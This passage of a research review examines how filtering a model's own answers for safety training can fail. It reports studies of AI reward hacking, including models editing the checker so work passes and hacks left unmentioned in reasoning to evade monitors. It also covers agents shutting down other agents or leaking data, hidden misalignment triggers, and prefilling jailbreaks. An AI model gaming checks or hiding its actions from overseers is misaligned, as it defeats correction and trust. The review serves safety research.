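| The prompts never settle how to behave, so the model falls back on pretraining | Possible for negative emotion, but not for the other two traits |
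| Certain prompts cause the trait whoever answers them | Also possible only for negative emotion |
| Pretraining fixes the trait, whatever the fine-tuning data | Ruled out for blackmail and date confusion, which Olmo's answers removed |

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The fine-tuned Olmo model may avoid blackmail only because it rarely notices the opportunity. The team also chose most of the prompt groups by guessing, and nearly every group they tried made some difference to the blackmail rate. The rate rose even when they used Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts, where one of the two writers had refused a request.

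An independent replication with open models gives more exact figures. Gemma 4, which blackmails almost every time in a version of the same scenario, wrote answers to 20,000 of Olmo's prompts. Training a Nemotron model on these answers raised its blackmail rate from 4.7% to 25.8%. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts left the rate almost unchanged at 26.2%. Keeping those prompts but replacing their answers with ones from a model that rarely blackmails lowered the rate to 8.7%.

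In another test, a Qwen model that often repeats Chinese state claims wrote the answers, and a small pretrained Llama model learned from them. A classifier found that only four of the 20,000 examples touched on sensitive Chinese topics. With those four removed, the trained Llama model still denied about 35% of the documented facts in a test on such topics, up from about 1% before training. Early follow-up work suggests that more general political content may be responsible. If so, the filter covered too narrow a topic.

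Searching more thoroughly for the trait did not help much either. When Gemma 3 passed negative emotion to a Qwen model, combining several passes of the judge removed almost twice as many examples as one pass, but the student's average negative-emotion score on a ten-point scale only fell from 0.68 to 0.63. The replication also tested whether the student expressed distress because it identified as Gemma. Removing every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google stopped the student from identifying as Gemma, but it expressed just as much distress.

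All these students learned from another model, so the results are about traits passing from one model to another. They show that an explicit filter for a trait can fail, but not that training a model on its own filtered answers would give it the trait.

### Subliminal learning

In the cases so far, a careful reader might find the trait in the data. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can also pass through text that seems unrelated to it. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A strict filter kept only answers that were in the right format and contained only numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on these lists, without the instruction about owls, and asked it about its favourite animal.

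In the version published in *Nature*, students of a GPT-4.1 teacher named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no such favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). That control is close to plain self-distillation, since the model trained on numbers it had generated without special instructions, and it developed no new preference.

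More worrying traits, such as misalignment, also passed from teacher to student. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher on insecure code, which made it misaligned more generally, and had it write number lists or reasoning for mathematics problems. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and kept only reasoning that was correct and looked aligned. Students trained on the filtered data still became misaligned. Neither language-model classifiers nor the researchers who read the data could reliably find the trait in it.

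The effect mostly requires teacher and student to start from the same weights. Training on numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could influence each other, probably because both came from the same checkpoint.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that makes this less mysterious. In simplified form, let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0 + \Delta$ the teacher's, where $\Delta$ is a small change that gives it the trait. For an input $x$, let $J(x)$ describe how the model's output responds to small changes in the weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J(x)\Delta$. A small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

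$$s = \eta \sum_x J(x)^\top J(x)\, \Delta$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. To see whether this step points towards the teacher, multiply it by $\Delta$:

$$\Delta^\top s = \eta \sum_x \|J(x)\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

This can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If the student started from different weights, its outputs would respond differently and the argument would fail. If teacher and student are the same model with the same prompt, $\Delta$ is zero and so is the step. The theorem shows only that the student's weights move in the teacher's general direction, not that the student acquires any particular trait.

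#### How fragile the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on the method of fine-tuning. The weights that LoRA adds to each original matrix $W_0$ are the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the weight change can use, and $\alpha$ controls its size. The researchers prompted Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models to love an animal, had them write numbers, and trained fresh copies of the same models on those numbers at different ranks. The effect was weak at very low ranks, stronger at middle ranks and weak again at high ranks, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

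The effect also depends on the system prompt, the fixed text that precedes a conversation. A Qwen model trained at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same system prompt used in training. With an empty system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%. When Nief and colleagues switched off the added weights at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, most of the effect disappeared.

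Subliminal learning may be less of a threat than it first seemed, at least for a developer who trains all the weights. But Nief and colleagues studied mainly animal preferences in small open models, and they could not explain the strong results with OpenAI's models because OpenAI does not reveal how its fine-tuning service works. The conditions for the effect are also not unusual, since both Gupta and colleagues' Llama experiments and the original ThinkSafe used LoRA, and most deployed models see the same system prompt, or at least the same formatting, every time. The LoRA explanation also does not account for Google DeepMind's results, in which traits passed between models with different starting weights.

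Testing only for the teacher's exact trait can miss some of the effect. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) prompted teacher models to favour a particular answer in a category such as colours or cities, using 30 favourites per category. They then trained students, which were copies of the same models, on unrelated text the teachers had written. In 75.3% of 900 evaluations, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher prompted to favour emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. Zhao and Zhong measured gains relative to the original model, so an answer that gained a lot can still be rare.

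A student can pick up a teacher's misalignment without training on text the teacher wrote. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), students wrote their own answers to harmless prompts, and a misaligned teacher built from the same original model only scored each token. Misalignment still passed to the students, and more strongly than when they trained on the teacher's text. On-policy self-distillation may carry the same risk if the scoring copy has different weights or an instruction with side effects. A yes/no judge of whole answers gives far less information, so it would probably transmit much less misalignment, but the experiments did not include one.

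### Removing harmful actions from an agent's record

For agents, the obvious filter is to delete the harmful steps. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, tested this on Llama 3.3 70B with records of an agent using software tools to carry out tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 1,000 records in which the agent sometimes did something harmful, such as shutting down another agent's process or using resources without permission, and then removed those actions to make a filtered version. As a control, Gemini also wrote similar records that were harmless from the start.

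The records contained only tool calls and results, with no written reasoning. After training the model on each set, Dixit put it in a scenario where it could leak confidential information.

| Training data | Writer | Leaked information |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | 4.6% |
| Records with harmful actions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.9% |
| Same records, harmful actions removed | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.6% |
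| Harmless from the start | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Harmless from the start | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| ToolACE, a public tool-use data set | Outside sources | 7.3% |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. Dixit calls this phantom transfer and suggests that the intention behind the data left traces throughout each record, perhaps in the choice or order of tools. This explains at most part of the increase, because the benign control, trained on harmless records by the same writer, accounts for about 11 of the 20 points. That leaves about 9 for whatever survived the filter.

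Those 9 points could also arise because deleting steps from a finished record may leave gaps that a record written from scratch would not have. A better control would delete harmless steps from harmless records. The test repeated a single prompt 1,000 times, and the trained models showed no misbehaviour in other tests for scheming. Gemini wrote the data and Llama learned from them, so this is also transmission from one model to another. The gap between Gemini's harmless records and Claude's suggests that the choice of model to write the data matters even when nobody asks for anything harmful.

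### Traits that appear only in some contexts

Whatever gets through a filter may also be hard to find afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues studied training sets that mix a little bad data with a lot of good data, which is roughly what an imperfect filter leaves. In one experiment, they had GPT-4.1 write recipes with a poisonous ingredient only in the fish dishes, then trained GPT-4o on a mixture in which 20% of the recipes were poisonous.

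The trained model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, often in ways that had nothing to do with recipes. Training on existing examples of insecure code had a similar effect. When 20% of the training data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time if the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Without that cue, the rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the training data was insecure code.

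Later training on good answers reduced the problem but did not quite remove it. After training on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples, a GPT-4o model previously trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of prompts with the coding cue, about ten times the rate without it. Askin and colleagues found that good examples from almost any subject brought misalignment close to zero, but they did not search for cues from the earlier training in this way. To find out whether a trait has survived, a developer should therefore test the model on prompts that resemble the rejected answers as well as on general questions.

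Another of their experiments comes closest to plain self-distillation. They instructed GPT-4.1 to write wrong answers to trivia questions, discarded answers containing words that began with "a", and trained the model on the rest with the instruction still in place. When tested on unrelated questions under the same instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when it had trained on wrong answers by Qwen3-32B. With a harmless variant of the instruction, or one asking for right answers, the self-trained model gave no misaligned answers.

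So even when the same model writes the answers and trains on them with the same prompt, training can be accompanied by bad behaviour outside the training topic. But the filter here kept wrong answers on purpose, so the result does not show that this would happen with a correct filter. DeepSeek-V3.1 became much less misaligned when trained on its own answers than when trained on another model's, but Qwen3-32B did not.

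### When removing the bad examples worked

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear success for filtering. Its task gives a model some numbers and asks for a formula that reaches a target. The model can also edit the program that checks the formula, so it can pass without solving the problem. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the training data without being told to cheat, but it had cheated in about 1.2% of the 15,599 solutions that passed the check.

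The researchers fine-tuned several models on this set, then ran reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the check. After both steps, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 96% of its answers. It did not learn to cheat from the same reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, cheating stayed near zero throughout the reinforcement learning. The model also solved about 78% of the problems honestly, more than with any other remedy they tried.

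Several differences could explain why a filter worked here and failed in the GPT-4o-mini experiment. An instruction to cheat shaped all of GPT-4o-mini's answers, including the honest ones, whereas o4-mini seems to have cheated only when it could not find a solution, so removing 1.2% of the data may have removed nearly all signs of cheating. The o4-mini data also contained only summaries of its reasoning, which may have left out some thoughts about cheating. Subliminal learning was also unlikely because the student belonged to a different model family from o4-mini.

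The filter could also use arithmetic to identify exactly which solutions were honest, an advantage that safety filters lack. Khalifa and colleagues tested it on only one student. Two of the eight models they put through reinforcement learning without any fine-tuning learned to cheat, so clean data can't protect every model from a flawed reward later. Askin and colleagues also cite a case from a company's real training in which removing episodes of reward hacking did not remove the misalignment that followed.

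### Filtering the reasoning as well

If the trait passed through the reasoning in the GPT-4o-mini experiment, a judge could reject honest solutions where the model had considered cheating in its reasoning. The researchers predicted, but had not tested, that halving the share of traces that mention tests would reduce the effect by 40% for GPT-4o-mini and by 70% for other models.

Putting pressure on a model's reasoning can go wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small reinforcement-learning run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty on shortcut-taking to a model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking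 in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model kept discussing hacks about as often as before, so penalising the reasoning probably caused the change. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

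That was a penalty in reinforcement learning, not a filter. New answers that took the shortcut without mentioning it received more reward than those that admitted it. One round of filtering gives a model much less chance to learn concealment, but it can still favour hacks that the reasoning doesn't mention. Suppose a model hacks in 10% of its answers and, as at the start of Google's run, doesn't mention 11.2% of those hacks. A filter that reads only the reasoning and removes every admitted hack would lower the hacking rate in the training set to 1.2%, but all the remaining hacks would be silent. Someone who then monitored the reasoning would see no hacking. Checking the solutions separately would remove this advantage for silent hacks if the check could recognise them.

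A filter on reasoning also has to distinguish planning to cheat from noticing a problem. A fifth of GPT-4o-mini's honest traces included a remark that a test was wrong, which a developer would want from an honest programmer. A judge that rejected every mention of the tests would discard those examples too, and the model might learn not to report faulty tests. A simpler precaution against hacking is to sample without any instruction that encourages it, which reduces the amount of suspicious reasoning to filter out.

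## What is lost by discarding the rejected answers

The developer has already spent resources generating and judging each answer that the filter discards. These answers show what the model should avoid, and they could also give it practice at recovering from a bad start. In mathematics, ignoring them does surprisingly little harm. It seems to do more harm when the aim is to remove a bad behaviour permanently.

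### What a rejected answer can teach

Rejected answers can add to the policy gradient when there are only a few samples, though they would add nothing with unlimited samples. The table shows how one step of size 1 on a single answer changes each answer's score in the earlier model, which has four possible answers to a dangerous request.

| Answer | Original probability | Train on one flat refusal | Penalise one full compliance |
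|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 0.60 | +0.40 | +0.60 |
| Explained refusal | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Partial compliance | 0.10 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Full compliance | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.95 |

Training on the flat refusal mostly makes the explained refusal less likely. Penalizing the harmful answer lowers its probability directly and makes both refusals more likely. But the penalty also makes partial compliance more likely, because a rejected answer doesn't show which answer would be right.

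Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models on either their correct answers or their wrong ones, using 7,500 mathematics problems with eight sampled answers each. Penalising wrong answers alone often worked as well as PPO or GRPO. One test used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, switched off. Penalising only its wrong answers raised its accuracy on the MATH test to 94.0%, almost the 94.5% it reaches with thinking switched on. Reinforcing only its correct answers brought no improvement, even though the model already had the ability to do better.

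*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) finds that models learn much more from plausible near-misses than from obvious errors, and that in one critical phase of training an extra wrong answer can improve accuracy ten times as much as an extra correct one. In safety training, a near-miss might be a rejected answer that opens with a refusal and then reveals the dangerous step.

Penalizing rejected answers is harder to control than rewarding accepted ones. Supervised fine-tuning can raise an accepted answer's probability no higher than 1, but a penalty on a rejected answer's log-probability can keep lowering it without limit. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *RIFT* that multiplying the training loss by a negative reward made training collapse. With a more stable version of the loss, training on both kinds of answer consistently beat rejection-sampling fine-tuning on mathematics.

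### How GRPO works

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the best-known method that learns from both accepted and rejected answers. GRPO compares each answer with others to the same prompt.

1. Sample a group of $G$ answers to a prompt from the current model. The original experiments used 64.
2. Give each answer a reward $r_i$, for example 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not.
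3. Calculate each answer's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group. If $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

4. Make the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable, and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable.
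5. Sample new answers from the updated model and repeat.

Step 4 includes a safeguard against large changes. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. GRPO maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

usually minus a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a rejected answer's token stops contributing once its probability has fallen by a fifth, so the penalty can't run away within one batch. PPO uses the same safeguard but trains a second network to predict rewards, which GRPO replaces with the group average.

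The advantages depend on how the rest of the group did, as this table shows for groups of eight.

| Accepted answers | Advantage of each accepted answer | Advantage of each rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 of 8 | no update | no update |

If a model usually resists a jailbreak but gives one harmful answer in eight, GRPO penalises that answer seven times as strongly as it rewards each safe one. Filtered fine-tuning discards the harmful answer and trains on the seven safe ones, which are the kind of answer the model already gives most of the time.

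### Accepted answers alone compared with both

GRPO also samples from a continually updated model, which helps whether or not the method uses rejected answers. In one *DeepSeekMath* experiment, filtered fine-tuning worked clearly better when the samples came from the latest version of the model than from a fixed early one. A fair test of the rejected answers' value therefore has to use the same sampling with and without them.

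Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on mathematics in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, drawing four answers to each of 1,024 problems per round. They tested RAFT, the repeated filtering method of Dong and colleagues, and RAFT++, an improved version that adds GRPO's clipping and adjusts for the answers coming from a slightly older model. They also tested Reinforce, a basic policy-gradient method with a reward of +1 or −1, and iterative DPO, which trains on pairs of answers and widens the gap in probability between the better and the worse one.

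| Method | Uses rejected answers | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | — | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8% | — |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| Reinforce | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++, which trains only on accepted answers, came within a point of GRPO. It learned faster at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a loss of variety in its answers, which left it with fewer new solutions to learn from.

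Xiong and colleagues also found that some rejected answers harm training. The largest improvement to Reinforce came from dropping problems for which every sampled answer was wrong, which GRPO does automatically. Lowering the probability of four wrong answers, when there is no right answer to make more likely, moves the model towards other answers that nobody has checked. They conclude that developers should choose carefully which rejected answers to use.

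Learning from the rejected answers does not require reinforcement learning. *NFT* (2025) describes a supervised method that also learns from the model's wrong answers and performs about as well as GRPO. It proves that the two methods are equivalent when every update uses fresh samples.

All these experiments covered mathematics, where a wrong solution may consist mostly of good steps. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model only on solutions with wrong final answers still improved it a lot, although a stronger model had written those solutions. Penalising every token of such a solution also penalises the good steps. A fully harmful answer contains less that is worth keeping, so penalties might work better in safety training, but experiments in mathematics can't show whether they do.

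### Why clean answers give no practice at recovery

Suppose someone asks a model how to break into a house, and the clean training answer begins "I can't help with that". SFT teaches the model to predict each token of this answer from the tokens before it, so the model learns what follows "I can't". No clean answer contains "Sure. First, check which windows", so the model isn't trained on what should follow those words. If it ever starts an answer that way, its safety training hasn't taught it how to stop.

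A filter could keep answers that start badly and recover, but these are rare. Suppose a model starts badly in 5% of its answers and recovers in a tenth of those cases. The judge accepts the 95% that start well and the 0.5% that recover, so about 5 in 1,000 accepted answers show a recovery. A model that matched the accepted answers exactly would always recover, because every bad start among them ends in recovery. But SFT puts almost no pressure on the model to learn this. If the model learned to start badly as rarely as the accepted answers do, but still recovered only a tenth of the time, its KL divergence from the distribution of accepted answers would be only 0.012.

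That model would give harmful answers to about 0.5% of ordinary requests. Someone who could write the first words of its answer would get a harmful answer 90% of the time. Another round of training would not help much, because bad starts are now so rare that only about one accepted answer in 1,900 would include a recovery from one.

Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers has the same problem. It can penalise a harmful continuation only if the model produces one, and a model that has learned to refuse from the first word almost never does. The rejected answers from early in training are therefore valuable as harmful openings for the model to continue from.

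#### Shallow safety alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found this weakness in the models of the time. They compared the safety-trained Llama 2 and Gemma models with their pretrained versions and found that the predictions differed mostly over the first few tokens of an answer. Safety training had largely taught the models to open with a refusal. The pretrained Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot".

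The safety-trained Llama 2 model almost never complied with harmful requests on its own, but it complied 42.1% of the time when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when they supplied 40. Attackers can supply these opening tokens to any open model.

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. Half the time, they put up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal, and trained the model only on the refusal. To preserve its other abilities, they mixed in its own answers to harmless requests. The attack then succeeded 2.8% of the time with five supplied tokens and 4.5% of the time with 40. On one test set, the success rate of an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples still undid the model's safety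 training.

#### What later work adds

Two later papers try to explain why safety training stays shallow. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) traces it to the training signal, which is concentrated in the early tokens and leaves later positions only partly trained. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) points to language models' tendency to continue in the direction the text has already taken. It also shows that harmful text inserted after a refusal can turn the answer back towards compliance.

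Training on rejected answers does not automatically solve the problem. Standard DPO uses them, but *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged version of preference training suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between positions 20 and 100.

*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest results for reasoning models. Its method, RECAP, starts half of the safety-related training examples with flawed reasoning by another model. This reasoning is unsafe for harmful requests and too cautious for harmless ones. The model being trained continues from there, and reinforcement learning rewards it for ending with a good answer. The table compares RECAP with SFT and with DAPO (a variant of GRPO), each used to train an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-distilled Llama on the same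 data set.

| Test | Before training | SFT | DAPO | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, harmful requests | 57.8% | 73.5% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| Safe answers, after unsafe reasoning | 45.1% | 57.5% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Safe answers, jailbreaks | 24.4% | 71.6% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Helpfulness score, harmless requests (XSTest) | 90.4 | 80.0 | 78.0 | 91.9 |

Training with DAPO, which learns from rejected answers, made the model much safer than SFT did when it had to continue from unsafe reasoning, but only slightly safer on jailbreaks. RECAP improved on both and was the only one of the three that did not make the model less helpful on harmless requests. Practice at recovering from excessive caution may explain this.

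The method depended on starting the model's reasoning with unsafe text. When Peng and colleagues started it with safe text instead, the model became less safe than with ordinary DAPO, apparently because it could earn the reward just by continuing. Using unsafe starts for every harmful request also worked less well than using them for half, because it gave the model no practice at starting safely.

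### Removing a known bad behaviour

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared training on good answers with methods that also use bad ones. They deliberately trained two kinds of misaligned model. One cheats on multiple-choice questions when the prompt hints at a wrong option, for example by noting that a professor favours answer E. The other was trained on insecure code and gives harmful answers to many unrelated questions.

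They then tried several ways to remove each behaviour. For the cheating model, SFT used 1,000 questions with misleading hints, each paired with sound reasoning and the correct answer. GRPO sampled four answers per question, rewarding the correct option and penalising the planted one. Their own method, PEARL, adds to GRPO by having the model continue from partial answers in which the misaligned model cheats. It saves these answers, cuts them off at random points, and scores and trains on only the continuation.

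The exploit rate is how often a hint makes the model switch to the planted wrong answer, counting only questions it answers correctly without the hint. The rate was 70.3% for the cheating version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and 71.9% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. To see whether the improvement lasted, He and colleagues trained the repaired models further, either on examples of cheating or on ordinary reasoning problems.

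| Exploit rate | SFT | GRPO | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, after repair | 5.9% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| then 500 cheating examples | 7.5% | 9.4% | 5.8% |
| then 2,000 cheating examples | 35.5% | 36.3% | 21.8% |
| or 6,000 ordinary reasoning examples | 11.1% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, after repair | 3.9% | 74.8% | 1.6% |
| then 6,000 ordinary reasoning examples | 4.5% | 5.2% | 4.0% |

On GPT-OSS-20B, GRPO did no better than SFT, so penalising bad answers was not enough to make the repair last. Training the model to continue from bad starts helped more. Further training on harmless reasoning data roughly doubled the exploit rate for every method, but the rate after PEARL was still only 4.1%.

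GRPO failed on Qwen3-4B. The exploit rate stayed at 74.8%, and accuracy on questions without hints fell from 46.8% to 25.1%. The model probably cheated so consistently that its groups of sampled answers seldom contained a good one to compare with the bad ones. One pass of SFT before GRPO lowered the exploit rate to 1.3%, but accuracy without hints was only 40.8%, compared with 47.4% after SFT alone.

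SFT also lasted better than PEARL in one case. After 2,000 cheating examples, the Qwen3-4B model repaired with SFT had a much lower exploit rate than the one repaired with PEARL. He et al. think this is because the SFT examples addressed the hints directly. When a developer knows exactly what triggers a behaviour, good answers to those prompts may be enough.

No such examples were available for the model trained on insecure code, because no particular cue triggered its behaviour. It gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time. SFT on general safety examples lowered this rate to 3.8%, but training on 18,000 examples of insecure code raised it again to 14.8%. When GRPO followed a short round of SFT, the rate rose from 3.2% to 6.3%. With PEARL in place of GRPO, it rose from 1.0% to 1.7%. PEARL drew up to three times as many samples as GRPO, which accounts for part of its advantage. In a separate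 comparison with equal numbers of samples and no SFT, the rate ended at 1.5% with GRPO and 0.1% with PEARL.

Bad starts seem to work best when the model has to recover from them on its own. He and colleagues also tested a supervised version, which followed each bad start with a fixed corrective sentence and a good answer. With this version on GPT-OSS-20B, the cheating model had an exploit rate of 8.4%, slightly worse than with plain SFT, and the rate rose to 35.4% after 2,000 cheating examples.

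These experiments compare SFT on good answers with training that also uses bad ones. They do not directly test self-distillation, because the SFT answers did not come from the model being trained. GPT-5 wrote the reasoning for the cheating model, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the safety examples for the other model. A model's own accepted answers might last better, since they require a smaller change, or worse, since they may contain traces of the bad behaviour. In an additional experiment on Qwen3-8B, a method labelled "SFT-Self" kept misalignment to about 1–2% or less through 30,000 examples of insecure code. He and colleagues do not explain the label, so the result is weak evidence either way.

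A developer could combine the two approaches by cutting rejected answers short, sampling continuations from the model, and keeping those that recover. This would still be rejection-sampled self-distillation, with different starting points. It would need a judge that can tell a real recovery from a harmful answer with an apology at the end.

### Deleting bad examples compared with correcting them

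A rejected answer also marks a prompt that the model handles badly. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, tested whether it is better to remove such examples or to replace their answers. He fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and an equal number of ordinary conversations, which made it misaligned on unrelated questions. He then repeated the training with a randomly chosen part of the bad advice either deleted or replaced with correct answers to the same questions, written by Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

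| Share of the bad advice changed | Misaligned answers after deletion | Misaligned answers after correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| A quarter | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| Half | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Correcting a quarter of the bad advice lowered misalignment by 9 points, while deleting that quarter lowered it by 1.7. With three training runs per version, the 95% interval for deletion runs from a fall of 5.4 points to a rise of 2.0, so deletion may have had a modest effect or none. Correction also worked better than deletion on a Gemma 4 model and with bad financial advice.

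Correcting bad examples instead of deleting them keeps the data set larger, so the remaining bad advice makes up a smaller share of it. This can't be the whole explanation, because correcting a quarter of the bad advice led to less misalignment than deleting half of it, even though the corrected data set was 37.5% bad and the other was 33% bad.

A more serious objection is that any good data might have helped as much as the corrected answers. When Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad advice and added correct answers to new medical questions, misalignment fell to 23.1%, about halfway between the results for deletion alone and for correction. He also tried to repair models that had already learned from the bad advice. A short round of training lowered misalignment to 2.4% with corrected answers and 2.5% with correct answers to other medical questions, but only to 14.9% with ordinary conversations.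 Good answers in the same subject seem to matter most, whether or not they address the original prompts.

This result is a reason for concern about a method that can only delete answers. It agrees with Google DeepMind's finding that replacing answers removed traits that remained when the team dropped the prompts instead. But it applies only indirectly to self-distillation. Epifano's models trained on harmful advice from another source, and at least half of that advice stayed in the data, whereas a good judge removes nearly all the harmful answers. An outside model also wrote the corrections.

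If a model gives ten harmful answers and one safe answer to a prompt, keeping the safe one works much like a correction. If one safe answer is enough to keep a prompt, the training data loses the prompt only when every answer fails the filter, which was very rare in the Llama experiments. Prompts are more likely to be lost when a developer samples only one answer for each, as in ThinkSafe, or requires every sampled answer to be safe.

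Developers should therefore keep a list of the prompts that drop out. If they can't get a good answer to one of them, Epifano's results suggest that adding good answers to similar prompts may help.

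## How the range of answers narrows

An exact yes/no filter leaves the accepted answers in their original proportions, so filtering alone does not make them more alike. In the four-answer example, flat refusals remain 2.4 times as common as explained ones. In practice the range of answers usually shrinks because of how developers sample, how few answers they keep, how the judge ranks them, and how often they repeat the process.

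### What changes the proportions

Developers often sample at temperatures below 1, which favours common answers before any judging starts. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between two tokens. If the flat and explained refusals start with different tokens, the flat one becomes 5.8 times as common as the explained one. A model that fits those samples exactly has the same odds at a temperature of 1. Sampling from that model at 0.5 raises the odds to 33 to 1, and a third round raises them to about 1,100 to 1.

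Ranking also shifts the proportions towards the answers the judge scores highest. In the four-answer example, two rounds of best-of-4 raised the probability of the explained refusal to 99%. The developer may have wanted that answer, but the model now rarely gives the other three. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows the same process in an image generator. The researchers repeatedly retrained it on images selected by preference, and it produced more and more aeroplanes, the most preferred of the ten classes in its data.

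A judge may also prefer typical answers. *Don't Repeat Yourself* cites research that attributes some of the sameness of chat models to human raters' preference for typical text, and a reward model trained on those ratings would learn the same preference.

Keeping only a few answers can remove rare kinds by chance, even if the judge has no preference. If a kind of answer makes up a share $s$ of the accepted answers, the chance that $n$ kept answers include none of it is

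$$(1-s)^n$$

If a style of refusal makes up 1% of a model's answers, it will be absent from 100 kept answers 37% of the time. If each round keeps 100 answers and the model reproduces their proportions exactly, the chance that the style has disappeared is 53% after two rounds and about 73% after five. Its average share over many such runs would still be 1%, because it becomes more common in the runs where it survives, but a developer ends up with the model from only one run.

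A style of answer that the filter removes is hard to regain. If the model fits the filtered answers perfectly, the style's probability is zero, and no judge can select it again. Real training usually leaves it a small probability, but finding a style with a 0.01% share could take about 30,000 samples.

Styles that occur across many prompts are less likely to be lost. Gupta and colleagues' training sets for the 8B Llama had one safe answer to each of 1,194 jailbreaks. A style that makes up 1% of answers would almost certainly appear in a set that size, while one that makes up 0.1% would be missing from 30% of such sets.

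### Model collapse

Research on this kind of loss began with models trained on unfiltered text. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, the process that occurs when each generation of a model learns from the previous generation's output. Robert and Qader (2026) summarise the process in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation. Rare content disappears first, and then the output converges on a narrow set of similar texts. They attribute the collapse to finite sampling, which also caused the loss in the lost-style example.

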